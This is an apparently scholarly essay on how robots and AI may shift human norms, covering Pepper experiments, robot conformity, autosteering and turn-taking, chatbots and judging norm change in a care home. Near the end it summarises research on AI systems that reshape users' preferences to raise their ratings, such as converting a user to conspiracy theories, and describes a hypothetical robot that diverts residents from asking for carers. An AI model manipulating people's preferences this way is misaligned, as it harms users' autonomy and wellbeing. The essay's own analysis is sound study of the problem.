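The result fits earlier work. *A Bayesian Analysis of Moral Norm Malleability during Clarification Dialogues* (2018) reported a Bayes factor of 1,069 for the same kind of weakening in an experiment using written dialogues. Jackson and Williams's new data were about 2,100 times more probable under an estimate from the text-based research than under no effect. Participants in the written version imagined talking to the robot, while those in the video version only watched, yet both groups shifted by similar amounts. If this holds up, a robot's remark could also influence bystanders, but the two experiments differed in other ways too.

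Jackson and Williams point out a gap in the experiment. Only one group heard a man ask a robot to knock over a computer, so his request might have changed people's minds, whatever the robot said. Participants may have thought that someone who works in the laboratory must have a reason, such as that the computer is broken. They would then have changed their view of knocking over this computer, but not of destroying equipment in general. Hearing the idea of knocking over a computer one more time could also have caused the shift.

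Jackson and Williams (2020), in *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests*, ran a second experiment that addresses the first of these doubts. They showed 80 people a video of a man who finds himself alone in the office, decides he deserves a bonus, and asks a Pepper robot to steal the cash box. Half heard the robot ask whether he meant the green box or the red one. The other half heard it answer that it could steal neither, because stealing is forbidden. People who heard the question rated the theft as more permissible. Since both groups heard the man's request, the request alone can't explain the difference.

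But this time participants gave ratings only at the end, so it is unclear whether the question weakened the norm or the refusal strengthened it. The evidence for an effect on people's own views was also weaker (a Bayes factor of about 19) than the evidence for an effect on their beliefs about the robot's views (about 12,900). People can apparently hear a robot condone theft and conclude that it has low standards without changing their own views much.

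Pepper's refusal came from a program designed to fix the problem, which works as follows:

1. When a command is ambiguous, the program lists its possible meanings.
2. It tries out each meaning in a simulated copy of the robot's surroundings and checks whether carrying it out would require anything forbidden or impossible.
3. If several meanings pass, the robot asks the person to choose among those only.
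4. If one passes, the robot says that it assumes this is what the person meant, and does it.
5. If none passes, the robot refuses and gives its reasons.

If someone tells the robot to fetch "the vase" and one of the two vases is too fragile to touch, the robot fetches the plastic one and explains why it won't fetch the other. Engineers can therefore remove this particular effect fairly easily once they know about it. Jackson and Williams suspect that other parts of dialogue software also respond before any moral check. A catalogue of norms that covers only a robot's actions will leave out what people infer from its remarks.

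These experiments are weaker evidence about norms than their titles suggest. In both, participants judged what a robot may do, and someone who thinks a robot may knock over a computer might still think a colleague may not. Participants weren't asked what they thought other people do or approve of, though Bicchieri defines social norms by those beliefs. They also rated actions on a screen and never had to decide whether to damage or steal anything. Jackson and Williams themselves ask whether the robot's influence would end when people leave the room.

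### Robots as a peer group

A robot that asks a question gives people a hint. Several robots that agree with each other can also pressure people to go along. Solomon Asch studied this kind of pressure among humans in 1951 by asking groups of students to say aloud which of three lines was as long as a target line. All but one student in each group worked for him, and on most rounds they gave the same wrong answer. The real participant, who answered after most of them, went along with the group on 32% of those rounds, although the right answer was obvious.

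Vollmer, Read and colleagues (2018), in *Children conform, adults resist*, repeated the experiment with robots. They randomly assigned 60 adults to do the task alone, with three people who worked for the researchers, or with three small humanoid robots. The people and the robots gave wrong answers on 12 of the 18 rounds. On those rounds, adults who sat with people made significantly more mistakes than adults who worked alone, and 83% of their mistakes matched the group's answer. Sitting with robots had no detectable effect on the number of mistakes adults made.

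Children reacted differently. The researchers tested 43 pupils aged seven to nine at a school in Plymouth, some alone and some with the three robots. When the robots were wrong, the children with them made more mistakes than the children who were alone. If robots had no influence, a difference that large would turn up about twice in a thousand experiments. When the robots were right, the children with them did no worse than those on their own, so the robots weren't just distracting them. The children gave the same wrong answer as the robots in 74% of their mistakes, compared with the roughly half expected if they had picked at random between the two wrong answers in each round.

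Vollmer and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Brandstetter and others in which adults also followed people and ignored four humanoid robots, even when the lines were hard to tell apart. The evidence on children is less complete. Vollmer and colleagues had no group of children with human peers, so they can't say whether robots influence children less than other children would. The children may also have deferred to the adult who had put the robots there. Vollmer and colleagues reply that most robots will belong to somebody, so they may often carry their owner's authority. A front-desk robot also carries its firm's authority if visitors assume that the firm approves of its manners.

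In the threshold model of how robots slow change, c is the weight people give a robot's act compared with a person's. For adults in the line experiment, c was too small to detect. But with 20 adults in each group, the researchers had only about a 78% chance of detecting even a fairly large effect, so c may be above zero. The robots were also small, and Vollmer and colleagues suggest that adults might be more likely to see adult-sized robots as peers.

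Judging the length of a line also differs from following a norm. A line's length stays the same whatever anyone says about it, so adults lose nothing by ignoring a robot that misjudges it. But whether people in an office still shake hands depends on what others do, and a newcomer can't work that out alone. That might make adults more willing to learn a norm from a robot, or less willing if they want to know what their colleagues do and don't count the robot as one.

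### Words people pick up from robots

Words are conventions, and people in conversation tend to adopt their partner's words, even when the partner is a robot. When a person and a robot refer to an object near them both, the person often switches to the robot's word for it. In an experiment that compared robot and human partners, people kept using words they had picked up from the robot after the interaction ended, though the effect was stronger with human partners. People who scored high on openness to experience were more likely to adopt unusual words, whether a robot or a person had used them.

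People adopt a machine's words partly because it may not understand others. In an experiment with a talking computer agent, people adopted more of its vocabulary once they had learned that it understood only the words it used. A customer who says "regular" because a coffee machine rejects "medium" may go back to "medium" with a human barista. But people keep using robots' words after a conversation ends, which suggests that they aren't only trying to make themselves understood.

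Grammar seems to be harder to shift. *Participants conform to humans but not to humanoid robots* (Beckner, Racz and colleagues, 2016) tested whether a group influences how people form the past tense of English verbs, and found that people followed other people but not robots. The findings may differ because two partners can settle on a name for an object between themselves, while all English speakers share the past tense. People might therefore accept a robot as a partner in a task but not as a member of their language community. None of these experiments tested this explanation directly, and the tasks differ in many other ways.

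If it is right, robots will establish conventions for new things more easily than they will change customs people already share. Staff on a hospital ward might adopt a robot's name for a new procedure within a week but keep greeting each other as before.

### Drivers who stop taking turns

Drivers who meet on a narrow road often take turns giving way. *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans* (Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis, 2023) tested whether people still do so when their toy-sized cars can avoid collisions automatically. This experiment comes closest to observing a norm form or collapse between people.

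In the main experiment, 240 online workers in the United States drove small robot cars remotely from home, looking through a camera on the car. Each pair of drivers played ten rounds. The two cars started at opposite ends of a single-lane road, and each had to reach the other end. A driver could earn a bonus of up to $1.50 per round, which fell steadily to nothing over 30 seconds. Pulling off the road to let the other car pass cut a driver's speed by 75%, and both drivers earned nothing if they crashed.

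Let b be what a driver earns on a clear road and c the cost of pulling over (a different c from the one in the threshold model), with b larger than c. The possible outcomes are:

- If both drivers go straight, they crash and earn 0.
- If one goes straight and the other pulls over, the first earns b and the second b − c.
- If both pull over, each earns b − c.

Game theorists call this the chicken game. With b = 10 and c = 4, two drivers who always pull over each earn 6 per round. Two who take turns each earn 10 in one round and 6 in the next, or 8 on average. To start taking turns, one driver has to give way first without knowing whether the other will give way in return.

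The researchers equipped some of the cars with autobraking, which stops the car once before an obstacle and then leaves the decision to the driver. Others had autosteering, which swerves off the road at the last moment. Some had both, and some had neither. The two drivers in a pair always had the same equipment and knew it. Half of the pairs could also send each other two messages, "Go ahead." and "Thank you!" There were 15 pairs for each of the eight combinations of equipment and messaging.

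| Equipment | Turn-taking without messages | Turn-taking with messages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.3% | 24.7% |
| Autobraking | 7.3% | 32.0% |
| Autosteering | 0% | 0% |
| Both | 5.3% | 5.3% |

*Share of rounds in which the drivers were taking turns to give way, from Shirado and colleagues.*

Drivers without driver-assistance equipment rarely took turns unless they could send messages, and drivers with autosteering never took turns. Those with autosteering drove at each other at speed, let the cars swerve, and sent few messages. The other driver had often gone past before a message could appear on the screen.

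Autosteering removes the reason for taking turns, because two cars that go straight no longer crash. Suppose an automatic swerve reduces a driver's earnings by only 1. Each driver then earns 9 if both go straight, and 10 if the other pulls over, so going straight is always better than pulling over, which earns 6. When both go straight, each also earns more than the average of 8 from taking turns. Something like this happened in the experiment. Among drivers who could send messages, those with autosteering earned an average of 65.4 cents per round, compared with 55.8 cents for those without equipment. They also earned more than the drivers elsewhere who managed to take turns.

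The cars with both autobraking and automatic steering are evidence that the norm disappeared even where drivers would have benefited from keeping it. These cars stopped first and then crawled off the road, so an automatic swerve cost more than an ordinary one, and drivers would have earned the most by taking turns. When they couldn't send messages, they gave way about as often as drivers with autobraking alone. But they rarely returned the favour, even when they could send messages. Shirado and colleagues suggest that people who know the machine will prevent a crash stop seeing the meeting as a problem they share. They concede that steering by hand takes mental effort, which might be an unmeasured burden, but point out that these drivers seldom left the swerve to the machine.

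The researchers also argue that people valued the reciprocity they had lost. Drivers were more satisfied with their partner when the partner gave way, regardless of how much they earned. Shirado and colleagues describe drivers without autosteering as having paid a 14.7% "surcharge" for the chance to reciprocate. That wording is misleading because the researchers assigned the equipment at random. Nobody could choose to give up reciprocity for higher earnings, so the experiment can't show how many people would have done so.

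The figures on selfishness also need care, because the researchers' measure gave drivers no credit for making room when the machine did the swerving. By that measure, people drove purely in their own interest 13.6% of the time without equipment and 79.3% of the time with autosteering. A driver who sensibly left the swerve to the car could look selfish even if he cared just as much about the other driver.

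### Does turn-taking come back?

In a further experiment with 60 people, Shirado and colleagues switched the autosteering on or off after the fifth round. When it came on, drivers quickly stopped giving way to each other. When it went off, they didn't noticeably start giving way. Over the last five rounds they did so about as rarely as one would have expected if the autosteering had stayed on, and they didn't change their speed or send more messages.

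This bears on whether the norm had disappeared or was only dormant. A norm can survive without anyone following it, as reciprocity did among the Ik, who repaired their roofs at night to avoid situations in which it applied. If autosteering had only spared drivers such situations, the norm should have taken effect again when those situations returned, but it didn't.

The evidence for this is slight, however. Only 15 pairs lost their autosteering halfway through, so the study could have missed a recovery. The whole session lasted about 18 minutes, and participants had only five rounds in which to recover, all with a partner who had just spent five rounds driving straight at them. They had good reason to expect no favours from that partner, but might still have taken turns with a stranger an hour later.

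*Realism Drives Interpersonal Reciprocity but Yields to AI-Assisted Egocentrism* (Shirado, Shimizu and colleagues, 2025) reported a similar pattern with 120 pairs. Some pairs drove real cars by remote control and others drove virtual cars on a screen. Drivers of real cars had fewer conflicts and did each other more favours. Autosteering again reduced this reciprocity and also weakened the advantage of real cars. Messages helped mainly when the cars were real and had no autosteering. Overlapping teams ran both experiments using the same game, so it would be useful for other researchers to try a different one.

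If people treat each other differently when they know that the cars are real rather than virtual, their reactions to a video of a robot next to a computer may differ from what they would think in the room. The Pepper experiments could therefore have overestimated or underestimated the effect.

Turn-taking between two strangers resembles a norm, but Shirado and colleagues inferred it from how people drove and didn't ask them what they expected of each other. The machines were also parts of the drivers' own cars and didn't interact with people socially. They changed how people treated each other by taking over a decision that people used to negotiate. Care robots could do the same. If two sisters take turns visiting their father, and a robot starts checking on him every night, neither has to ask the other to cover for her, and the sisters may lose the habit of exchanging such favours.

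### From voice assistants to people

The drivers in each pair treated each other differently while both were using the machines. Spillover would have to appear when people deal with each other with no machine involved. The usual example is a voice assistant, such as Siri or Alexa. Voice assistants aren't social robots like Pepper, but they can be used to test the same mechanism, because their owners can give them orders all day without saying "please". Jackson and Williams say it is unknown whether an assistant like Siri could weaken norms as Pepper did.

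Surveys can show how many owners are rude to their assistants, but someone who is rude to a machine isn't necessarily rude to people. Even if the same people were rude to both, this wouldn't show that one caused the other. In a hypothetical group of 100 owners, 40 are curt by temperament. If 30 of these 40 snap at their assistant, and so do 15 of the 60 courteous owners, then 30 of the 45 who snap at it (67%) are curt with people, compared with 10 of the 55 who don't (18%). A survey would find a strong link, even though the assistants in this example made nobody ruder.

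A survey that found no link would also be hard to interpret. Assistants might make all their owners slightly more curt, even those who always say "please", by getting them used to instant obedience. Polite and rude owners would then change by the same amount, so comparing them would not reveal the effect. To detect it, researchers would have to compare people who have an assistant with similar people who don't.

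Robots seem more likely to shift children's norms than adults'. Children gave weight to robots' answers, whereas adults gave them none, and children are still learning which manners suit which company. But they also learn early that they can't talk to a teacher as they talk to a brother, so they could learn a separate way of talking to machines. An experiment could test whether children's habits with machines carry over to people by randomly giving families either an assistant that answers only polite requests or one that answers any request. Months later, observers who didn't know which assistant each family had would record how the children spoke to other people.

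Such an experiment should also measure the opposite effect. A child who has to say "please" to a smart speaker might become more polite to people, or she might learn the less desirable lesson that "please" is just a word that gets her what she wants.

### Chatbots with moral principles

The best evidence that a machine's influence can last comes from chatbots. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, a recent preprint, describes two experiments in which people had long exchanges with a language model, 15,985 in all. The researchers programmed one version with deontological principles, which judge an act by whether it respects duties and rules, and another with utilitarian principles, which judge an act by its consequences for everyone's welfare. People's moral inclinations moved towards the principles of the version they had talked to, and most of the shift remained two weeks later.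 The shift also changed how they evaluated policies on contentious social issues.

The researchers registered both experiments in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards. They think people had internalised the principles and weren't just agreeing out of politeness, and a shift that lasts two weeks is harder to explain by politeness alone.

The effect of a front-desk robot might not last as long. People who change their minds after a long conversation with a chatbot may have heard a reason they find convincing. A visitor who keeps shaking hands because the robot does hasn't heard any reason to, and might stop as soon as she notices that nobody else shakes hands. We can therefore learn little from the chatbot result about robots that only act, and more about companion robots that talk to the same person every day.

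A shift in moral inclinations is also different from a change in a social norm, because someone can become more utilitarian while believing that her neighbours haven't. But if one company's model talks to a large part of a population, many people may shift in the same direction and notice it in each other, and their expectations would then change along with their opinions. The experiments didn't test this. People also use competing products and can discuss what they hear with friends who use a different one.

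### How strong the evidence is

| Question | Evidence from robots | Evidence from other machines | Strength for robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does one person's judgment or conduct shift? | Ratings after Pepper's question; children's answers about lines; words copied from robots | Moral inclinations after talking to chatbots | Moderate |
| Does the shift last? | Words kept after the interaction; no recovery of turn-taking in five rounds | Moral shift after two weeks | Weak |
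| Does it reach dealings with people? | Less turn-taking between drivers with autosteering | Changed views on social policy | Weak |
| Does a group's norm change? | None from these experiments | New conventions in groups of people and language-model agents | Very weak |

The evidence on individual judgment deserves a higher grade than the rest because researchers have found the Pepper effect in written dialogues, in videos and with two different offences. It falls short of the top grade because the experiments come from the same line of research and rely on ratings by online participants. The results for adults also look inconsistent at first, since adults ignored three robots in the room that were wrong about a line, but a single robot in a ten-second video seemed to change their view of knocking over a computer.

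One possible explanation is that people rely on a robot when it seems to know something they don't. Anyone can see which line is longer, but a viewer can't know whether a computer in someone else's laboratory is still needed. The viewer may therefore take the robot's question as a clue. The experiment with four robots is some evidence against this, because adults ignored those robots even when the lines were hard to judge. Still, a robot that gets a line wrong looks defective, while one that asks a sensible question about a strange order looks well informed. If this explanation is right, robots will influence adults most in unfamiliar places, such as a new workplace or a hospital they have never visited.

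The other questions remain open mostly because few researchers have studied them. In *Beyond Moral Dilemmas* (2017), Arnold and Scheutz complained that much of the research on people's ethical reactions to robots consisted of short encounters between one person and one robot. They asked for longer studies in the places where people live and work, with several people and robots present. They describe a family whose robot plays a clapping game with a child. The child gets frustrated and pushes the robot, the parent angrily pulls the child away, and the robot offers the child a game and its warm lap. Researchers could record the child's immediate reaction during a laboratory visit, but they would need a longer study to learn whether she still goes to her parents for comfort a year later.

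The turn-taking experiment is the best evidence that machines can change how people treat each other, because the researchers controlled who had the machines and the effect was large. But each driver dealt with only one partner, who had the same equipment. In real traffic, a driver with autosteering also meets drivers without it, who might resent her for never giving way and pressure her to yield. So a norm may survive in a town even if it breaks down in isolated pairs.

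The closest evidence on how robots might shift the norms of a whole group is still Chen and colleagues' experiment, which used mixed groups of people and language-model agents but no robots. Qiu and colleagues' data on messages to ChatGPT don't measure norms.

To tell whether robots have changed a norm, researchers need to know what people expect of each other as well as what they do. Pedestrians who step aside for a delivery robot may simply want to avoid a collision, as they would with a shopping trolley. Stepping aside becomes a norm when pedestrians expect it of each other and think badly of someone who blocks the robot's way. Researchers have to ask pedestrians about this, or watch how bystanders react when somebody refuses to move.

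A hospital group could run a suitable trial by choosing 20 similar wards and giving robots to ten of them at random. Before the robots arrive and a year later, researchers would ask the nurses on every ward how quickly they go to a patient who calls out, how quickly they think their colleagues go, and how many colleagues would disapprove of a nurse who responded slowly. The last two answers measure the expectations that make up a social norm. Comparing these answers with what colleagues say about themselves would also reveal any pluralistic ignorance. The trial would need many wards because nurses on the same ward influence each other, so 300 nurses on 20 wards would provide much less independent evidence than 300 strangers.

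## By what standard a norm change can be judged

If robots change the norms by which people judge robots, people's later approval may be a result of that change. In an invented care home with 40 residents and no robots, nearly everyone thinks that a lonely resident should have a person to sit with in the evening, and that the staff should see to it. The home then gives each resident a companion robot and, over two years, cuts the evening shift from four carers to two. By the end, most residents spend their evenings talking to their robots and think it selfish to ring for a carer just to chat. When a researcher asks whether they are content with this, 32 of the 40 say yes.

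Some of the 32 may have found that they like the robots. Some may have lowered their hopes because two carers can't sit with anyone for long. Others may be hiding their discontent because they think everyone else is happy (pluralistic ignorance). The group of residents has also changed. If only 16 of the 40 lived there before the robots came, the 32 might be 22 of the 24 newcomers and only 10 of the 16 who remember the old evenings.

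### Too early or too late

In 1980 the British technology scholar David Collingridge described a dilemma about controlling technology. People can easily change a technology while it is new, but they can't yet foresee its effects. By the time they know the effects, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. In the first month, the care home could easily send the robots back. Two years later, the managers know how the robots affect evenings at the home, but returning them would be harder because two carers have left and the home has spent their wages on something else.

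*Ethics from Within* (Kudina and Verbeek, 2019) describes a moral version of Collingridge's dilemma, in which people can't count on recognising a technology's bad effects even when they see them. People who judge a technology early use values that it may later change. Waiting for more information doesn't solve the problem, because by then the technology may already have changed the values people use to judge it.

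Kudina and Verbeek suggest looking at the period when people are still working out what their values mean. They studied online discussions of Google Glass, a pair of spectacles with a camera and a small display. People usually define privacy as control over information about oneself. Nickel, Kudina and van de Poel (2022) report in *Moral Uncertainty in Technomoral Change* that other conceptions developed alongside this one, with consequences for how people make memories, behave in public and build an identity.

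Kudina and Verbeek acknowledge that this kind of foresight is modest. It can show which values are under pressure but not which meaning people will eventually adopt. Google stopped selling the consumer version of Glass in 2015, so nobody could check which meaning became standard. A care home could still use the method in the first few months by listening to how people talk. If a resident who has chatted to her robot all evening says she was alone, she still understands "company" in the old sense.

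### Four standards for the care home

One option is to judge the change by the norms people held before it, and by this standard the care home has got worse. The best argument for this standard is that the robots had no part in forming those norms, so nobody can win approval for the change by first altering the norms of the people judging it. Residents also moved in, and their families paid, on an understanding of what care would include.

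Like the end of duelling, the early pregnancy test shows a problem with judging changes by earlier norms. This standard protects whatever people happened to believe when a technology arrived. From the late 1970s, women could find out at home whether they were pregnant, without a doctor. Nickel and his co-authors quote a practitioner who wrote to a medical journal in 1976 that such kits were potentially dangerous and that legislation should limit their use. Many health officials and women's magazines implied that women who bought the test were immoral, and some women travelled to another town to buy one. By those norms, private testing was a change for the worse, yet few people today would want to reverse it.

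Another option is to judge by the norms people hold afterwards. Residents can only guess what living with robots is like until they have done it. The philosopher L. A. Paul argued in 2014 that some experiences are transformative, meaning that they teach people something they could not have learned any other way or change what people care about. Becoming a parent can do both. If living with a robot is like this, people who have never tried it are poor judges of it. By this standard, the change in the care home looks acceptable.

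But a thorough enough change can pass this test by altering the values people use to judge it. *Nudging for changing selves* (Pettigrew, 2022) discusses a similar test for nudges, which are ways of presenting a choice that steer people without removing any options. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed that a nudge is legitimate if the person would approve of it afterwards, given full information, time to reflect and no lapses of reasoning. Paul and Sunstein later found a problem with this test. Suppose the government nudges someone who wants to stay childless into adopting a child. He bonds with the child, his values change, and he is glad. The nudge passes, although the government steered him towards a goal he didn't have, knowing that this would change his goals.

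Pettigrew also adapts a harsher case from the philosopher Elizabeth Harman. Deborah has a virus. If she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty, but if she waits three months there is no such risk. Whichever child she has, she will love that child and not wish for a different one. So if she conceives now she will be glad she did, but that is a bad reason to do it. Turkle fears this kind of contentment in lonely people who come to expect no more than a robot.

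Pettigrew thinks that requiring approval both before and after the change fails too. One reason to agree is that this would give people who hold the earlier norms a veto, so the doctors of 1976 could still have blocked the pregnancy test.

A more promising standard is whether people would endorse the change if they knew how it came about. This can separate people who were won over from people who were manipulated. Suppose the researcher tells the residents that the home cut the evening shift to save money, and that the manufacturer programmed the robots to change the subject whenever someone asked for a carer. If residents still approve, their contentment doesn't depend on ignorance. Pettigrew points out that someone can be glad of her choice without being glad that anyone nudged her into it. So the researcher should ask residents both whether they like their robots and whether they are glad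 that the home changed their evenings in this way.

Deborah's case is also a problem for this standard, because she knows everything and is still glad. The standard can also err in the other direction, since a discreditable origin may turn people against a good norm. Promoters of the contraceptive pill had ties to the eugenics movement, which led people to question their motives. A woman could be appalled by those ties and still be right to value control over her own pregnancies.

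Many care-home residents also have dementia, so someone else would have to work out what they would say if they understood. This requires contestable judgments about what it means to think clearly. In one of Pettigrew's examples, a nudge leads someone to pay £200 a month into a pension instead of £140. Whether he would approve on reflection depends on how much he cares about his old age, and scholars disagree about whether it is irrational to care little about it.

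The last option is a standard that doesn't depend on anyone's norms, such as welfare or rights, and so stays the same when norms change. The home can compare residents' sleep, falls and rates of depression before and after the robots arrive, and check whether residents who ask for a person rather than a robot get one. If newcomers are content only because they have never known anything else, their health might still show that they are worse off.

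Welfare is hard to define. A resident who has avoided company all her life, for example, may sincerely prefer the robot. If welfare includes hours of human contact, the robot has harmed her. But if she may decide for herself what is good for her, the residents who have merely adapted may do the same.

Rights can stay the same on paper while their meaning changes. In 1968, for example, a Harvard Medical School committee set out criteria for brain death. Surgeons could still take organs only from dead donors, but patients whom doctors would previously have considered alive now counted as dead. A promise of daily care can change in the same way once robots count as carers.

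The standards have different weaknesses, so they are more useful together than alone. In the care home, the norms from before and after the change conflict, so the change has to be judged mainly by its effects on health, whether residents can still get a person when they want one, and what the 16 long-standing residents think once they know about it. Their answers matter especially because they can compare the two kinds of evening.

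### Weighing earlier and later selves

Perhaps nobody has to choose between the earlier judge and the later one. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Pettigrew argues that a person whose values may change should combine the values of her past, present and future selves. Cardiff University's *Choosing for changing selves I* gives the reasons. A decision affects her future selves, so they deserve some weight. Her past selves may have made sacrifices that led to her present position, so perhaps they do too.

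In the simplest version, the value of an outcome is a weighted average of how the different selves rate it. Suppose a resident now rates an evening with a person at 7 out of 10 and an evening with a robot at 2. If the home brings in robots, she will come to rate robot evenings at 9. If it doesn't, she will go on rating evenings with a person at 7. Leave out her past self, and let w be the weight of her later self. Then robot evenings are worth

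2(1 − w) + 9w = 2 + 7w

and evenings with a person are worth 7. The robots come out ahead only if w is more than 5/7, or about 71%.

This is a sensible compromise, but it doesn't remove the original worry that a change looks better the more thoroughly a machine changes people. If the robot wins her over so completely that she rates it at 10, the required weight falls to 62.5%. The calculation also assumes that her earlier and later ratings are on the same scale. It was designed for someone deciding about her own life, but here the home decides for her. Newcomers have no earlier self who knew the old evenings, so averaging over selves can't give the old norm any weight in their case.

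### Machines that can change what people want

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) expresses the problem mathematically. The paper concerns AI systems in general, but it applies to any robot that learns to please its users. In the Markov decision processes that engineers use to plan a robot's actions, one fixed reward function scores every step. The paper replaces it with a family of functions R_θ, where θ is everything in the person's current state of mind that affects how she evaluates things. The machine's actions can change θ as well as the outside world. The paper calls a situation normatively ambiguous if no single policy is best according to every θ the person could reach.

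In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob rates the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates each further exposure at +100. If the system adds up his ratings as he gives them, the total is −100 after one step, 0 after two and +100 after three, so it will convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead. A companion robot that maximised residents' ratings of their evenings could have a similar incentive to wean them off human company.

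Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives for such a system and find a flaw in each.

| Objective | What the system aims for | Main flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The best total of ratings as people give them | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Final reward | The best rating of the whole period by people at the end | Leaves the system free to change them first |
| Initial reward | The best rating of the whole period by people as they were at the start | Can lock in early preferences |
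| Natural-shifts reward | The best rating by people as they would have become if the system had done nothing | Gives up on improving their preferences further |
| Constrained real-time reward | The same as real-time reward, without altering how preferences develop | Often leaves little to do |
| Myopic reward | The best rating of the next step only | Can still favour clickbait, and limits what the system can do |
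| Privileged reward | The best rating by one set of preferences that designers consider correct | Somebody has to choose that set |
| ParetoUD | An outcome no worse than inaction by any preferences people could come to have | Often permits only inaction |

Initial reward corresponds roughly to judging by earlier norms, final reward to judging by later norms, and privileged reward to judging by an independent standard. Initial reward has a further flaw, which Carroll and colleagues illustrate with a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but if he becomes one he will hate it. A system that optimized for his original ambition would make him a poet and keep him one even though he hated it.

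The standard of informed endorsement has no direct counterpart in the table, because the framework lets people rate what happens to them but not, directly, how their preferences changed. Carroll and colleagues list this as a limitation and suggest adding ratings of preference change. The gap is serious for the care home, since residents might accept robot company and still object to how the home got them to accept it.

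We also can't tell from the numbers whether an influence is good. Suppose that instead of conspiracy theories the system offers Bob a choir. He hates the first rehearsal (−100) and loves every later one (+100). The mathematics is the same, but most people would now approve of the influence. Carroll and colleagues conclude that it may be impossible to identify the right objective from the formal structure alone, so somebody has to make a moral judgment about the particular case.

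Several of the objectives also require knowing what would have happened without the system, which is hard to establish in a care home. Residents' values would have changed anyway. Pettigrew cites evidence that emigrants' values move some way towards those of their new country, and moving into a care home may have a similar effect. The home might also have cut the evening shift without buying robots. The robots may look good if the alternative was two carers and no robots, even though they look bad compared with four carers.

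Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help each other acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count when. They think their model could be extended to a society's changing norms by letting θ stand for a group's combined preferences. This extension would still leave out what people believe about each other.

### What people mean by "outdated" and "progress"

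Moral relativists and moral realists can both call a norm outdated if they only mean that a group is giving it up. But someone who says it is outdated to expect women to defer at work usually means that people were wrong to expect it. Hopster and his co-authors make a similar point about "moral progress", which implies a favourable verdict, and note that recent writers on moral revolutions tend to avoid giving one.

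A relativist holds that norms are right or wrong only by the standards of some group or period, but she can still criticise a norm for conflicting with the group's other standards. If a company's staff already believe that male and female leaders deserve equal respect, and then start to act on this belief, she can call the change progress by their own standards. If the residents of the care home still think that nobody should be left to cry alone, she can cite that belief to criticise the new evenings. But if they have given up every belief that counted against the robots, she can only say that the change is progress by the new standards and decline by the old ones.

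Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks. On this view, a norm can be wrong even while people follow it, as with honour killing, and a group can abandon a norm that was right. Norms progress when they get closer to the moral truth. Realists can say that people always had a duty not to endanger each other, and that shaking hands violated it in April 2020 but not in 2023. A norm can therefore become wrong and then right again without any change in morality. Danaher and Sætra leave room for this view by studying only changes in what people believe and do, and taking no position on whether moral truth changes.

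The realist can say that all 40 residents might be mistaken, which the relativist finds hard to say. But the realist needs some way to find out whether they are, and if he grew up with companion robots, his own sense of what lonely people need may also have shifted. The moral version of Collingridge's dilemma therefore makes it hard for the realist to get reliable evidence and for the relativist to explain what the verdict could mean.

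### Moral uncertainty and judging in advance

During a norm change, people are often unsure for a time which values apply to their situation, or how. Nickel and colleagues call this moral uncertainty, and people usually find it distressing. Moral inquiry is their attempt, mostly together, to find values and concepts that resolve the uncertainty.

Before doctors settled on the idea of brain death, they were uncertain in this way about comatose patients on ventilators. One neurologist recalled that they had no language to describe such patients. In 1957 anaesthetists asked Pope Pius XII for guidance, and he replied that defining death was up to doctors. Two American newspapers drew opposite conclusions from his answer. These people were unsure how to treat such patients because they didn't know what to call them, not because they were hesitating between rival ethical theories.

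Nickel and colleagues offer this as an explanation of why some changes are so disruptive, but it also suggests a test of how a change came about. The test is whether the people affected noticed that there was a question and had a chance to work on it together. Residents of a care home might never get that chance if the home brought in robots for sleepless nights, then for late evenings, then for the hours after supper, without anyone asking whether a robot counts as company. Nickel and colleagues suspect that social media bypass inquiry by dividing people into groups that don't reason with each other. Companion robots might also bypass it if residents stay in their rooms with them and stop talking to each other.

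A norm change can pass this test and still be bad, because a group can inquire carefully and reach a bad answer. Critics say, for example, that the brain-death criteria owed too much to the demand for organs. Distress doesn't show that a change is wrong either, since people feel it about good changes too. The evidence comes from only three cases, all medical (the pregnancy test, the pill and brain death). Signs of uncertainty also appeared well after the technologies did, sometimes by several years, which makes them less useful for avoiding mistakes.

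Tsjalling Swierstra, Dirk Stemerding and Marianne Boenink developed techno-moral scenarios to help people judge a norm change earlier. In their theory, morality mostly consists of routines that people follow without thinking. A new technology disturbs a routine, people argue about it, and the argument may end in a new routine. A scenario is a plausible story about how this could happen. A scenario for the care home could begin with staff who sit with lonely residents, then introduce the robots, and then describe a quarrel after a woman dies with only her robot beside her. In one ending, the home guarantees a human visitor every evening. In another, families come to think of a robot at the bedside as a comfort and pay extra for it.

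Reading both endings lets people react to a future norm before they hold it. A family that finds the second ending chilling has noticed something it might miss ten years later. But the endings may be plausible without being probable, and the family is still judging them by present values. People in 1976 might have been just as chilled by a story about teenagers buying pregnancy tests at the chemist's.

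Nickel and colleagues criticise the theory behind the scenarios. Routines can change without controversy, as when robots gradually take over more of the evening. Controversy can also break out before anyone has used a technology, and so before any routine has changed. And a new practice can develop beside an old one without replacing it, as the new conceptions of privacy did with Google Glass. Scenarios built only around public quarrels would therefore miss the quiet changes, which are probably the most likely in a care home.

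The home can partly protect itself against later changing its mind by writing down, before the robots arrive, what it would count as a failure, such as fewer visits from relatives or longer waits for residents who ask for a carer. It can also keep all four carers on the evening shift for the first year. If the managers later want to drop one of the criteria, they will at least have to explain whether they have learned something or merely got used to the robots.

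## Whose norms should govern the design of robots

Someone has to choose the voice of a robot that gives spoken instructions. In a hypothetical warehouse, a company is about to introduce a robot that hands out tasks to 40 staff. Nearly all of them think women and men deserve equal respect as leaders, but 28 say they would rather take orders from a masculine voice. Two of the five shift leaders are women. A masculine voice might speed up the work, but it might also strengthen the assumption that orders come from men.

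Some of the 28 may prefer a masculine voice only because they find a deep voice easier to hear over the forklifts. The company could check this by playing them masculine and feminine recordings that are equally easy to understand. If they still prefer the masculine voice, the company has to decide whose views should count.

### Developers and experts

The company could leave the choice to the robot's developers, who can read the research on how people react to voices and refuse to build a prejudice into their product. Customers also know whom to blame if the choice turns out badly.

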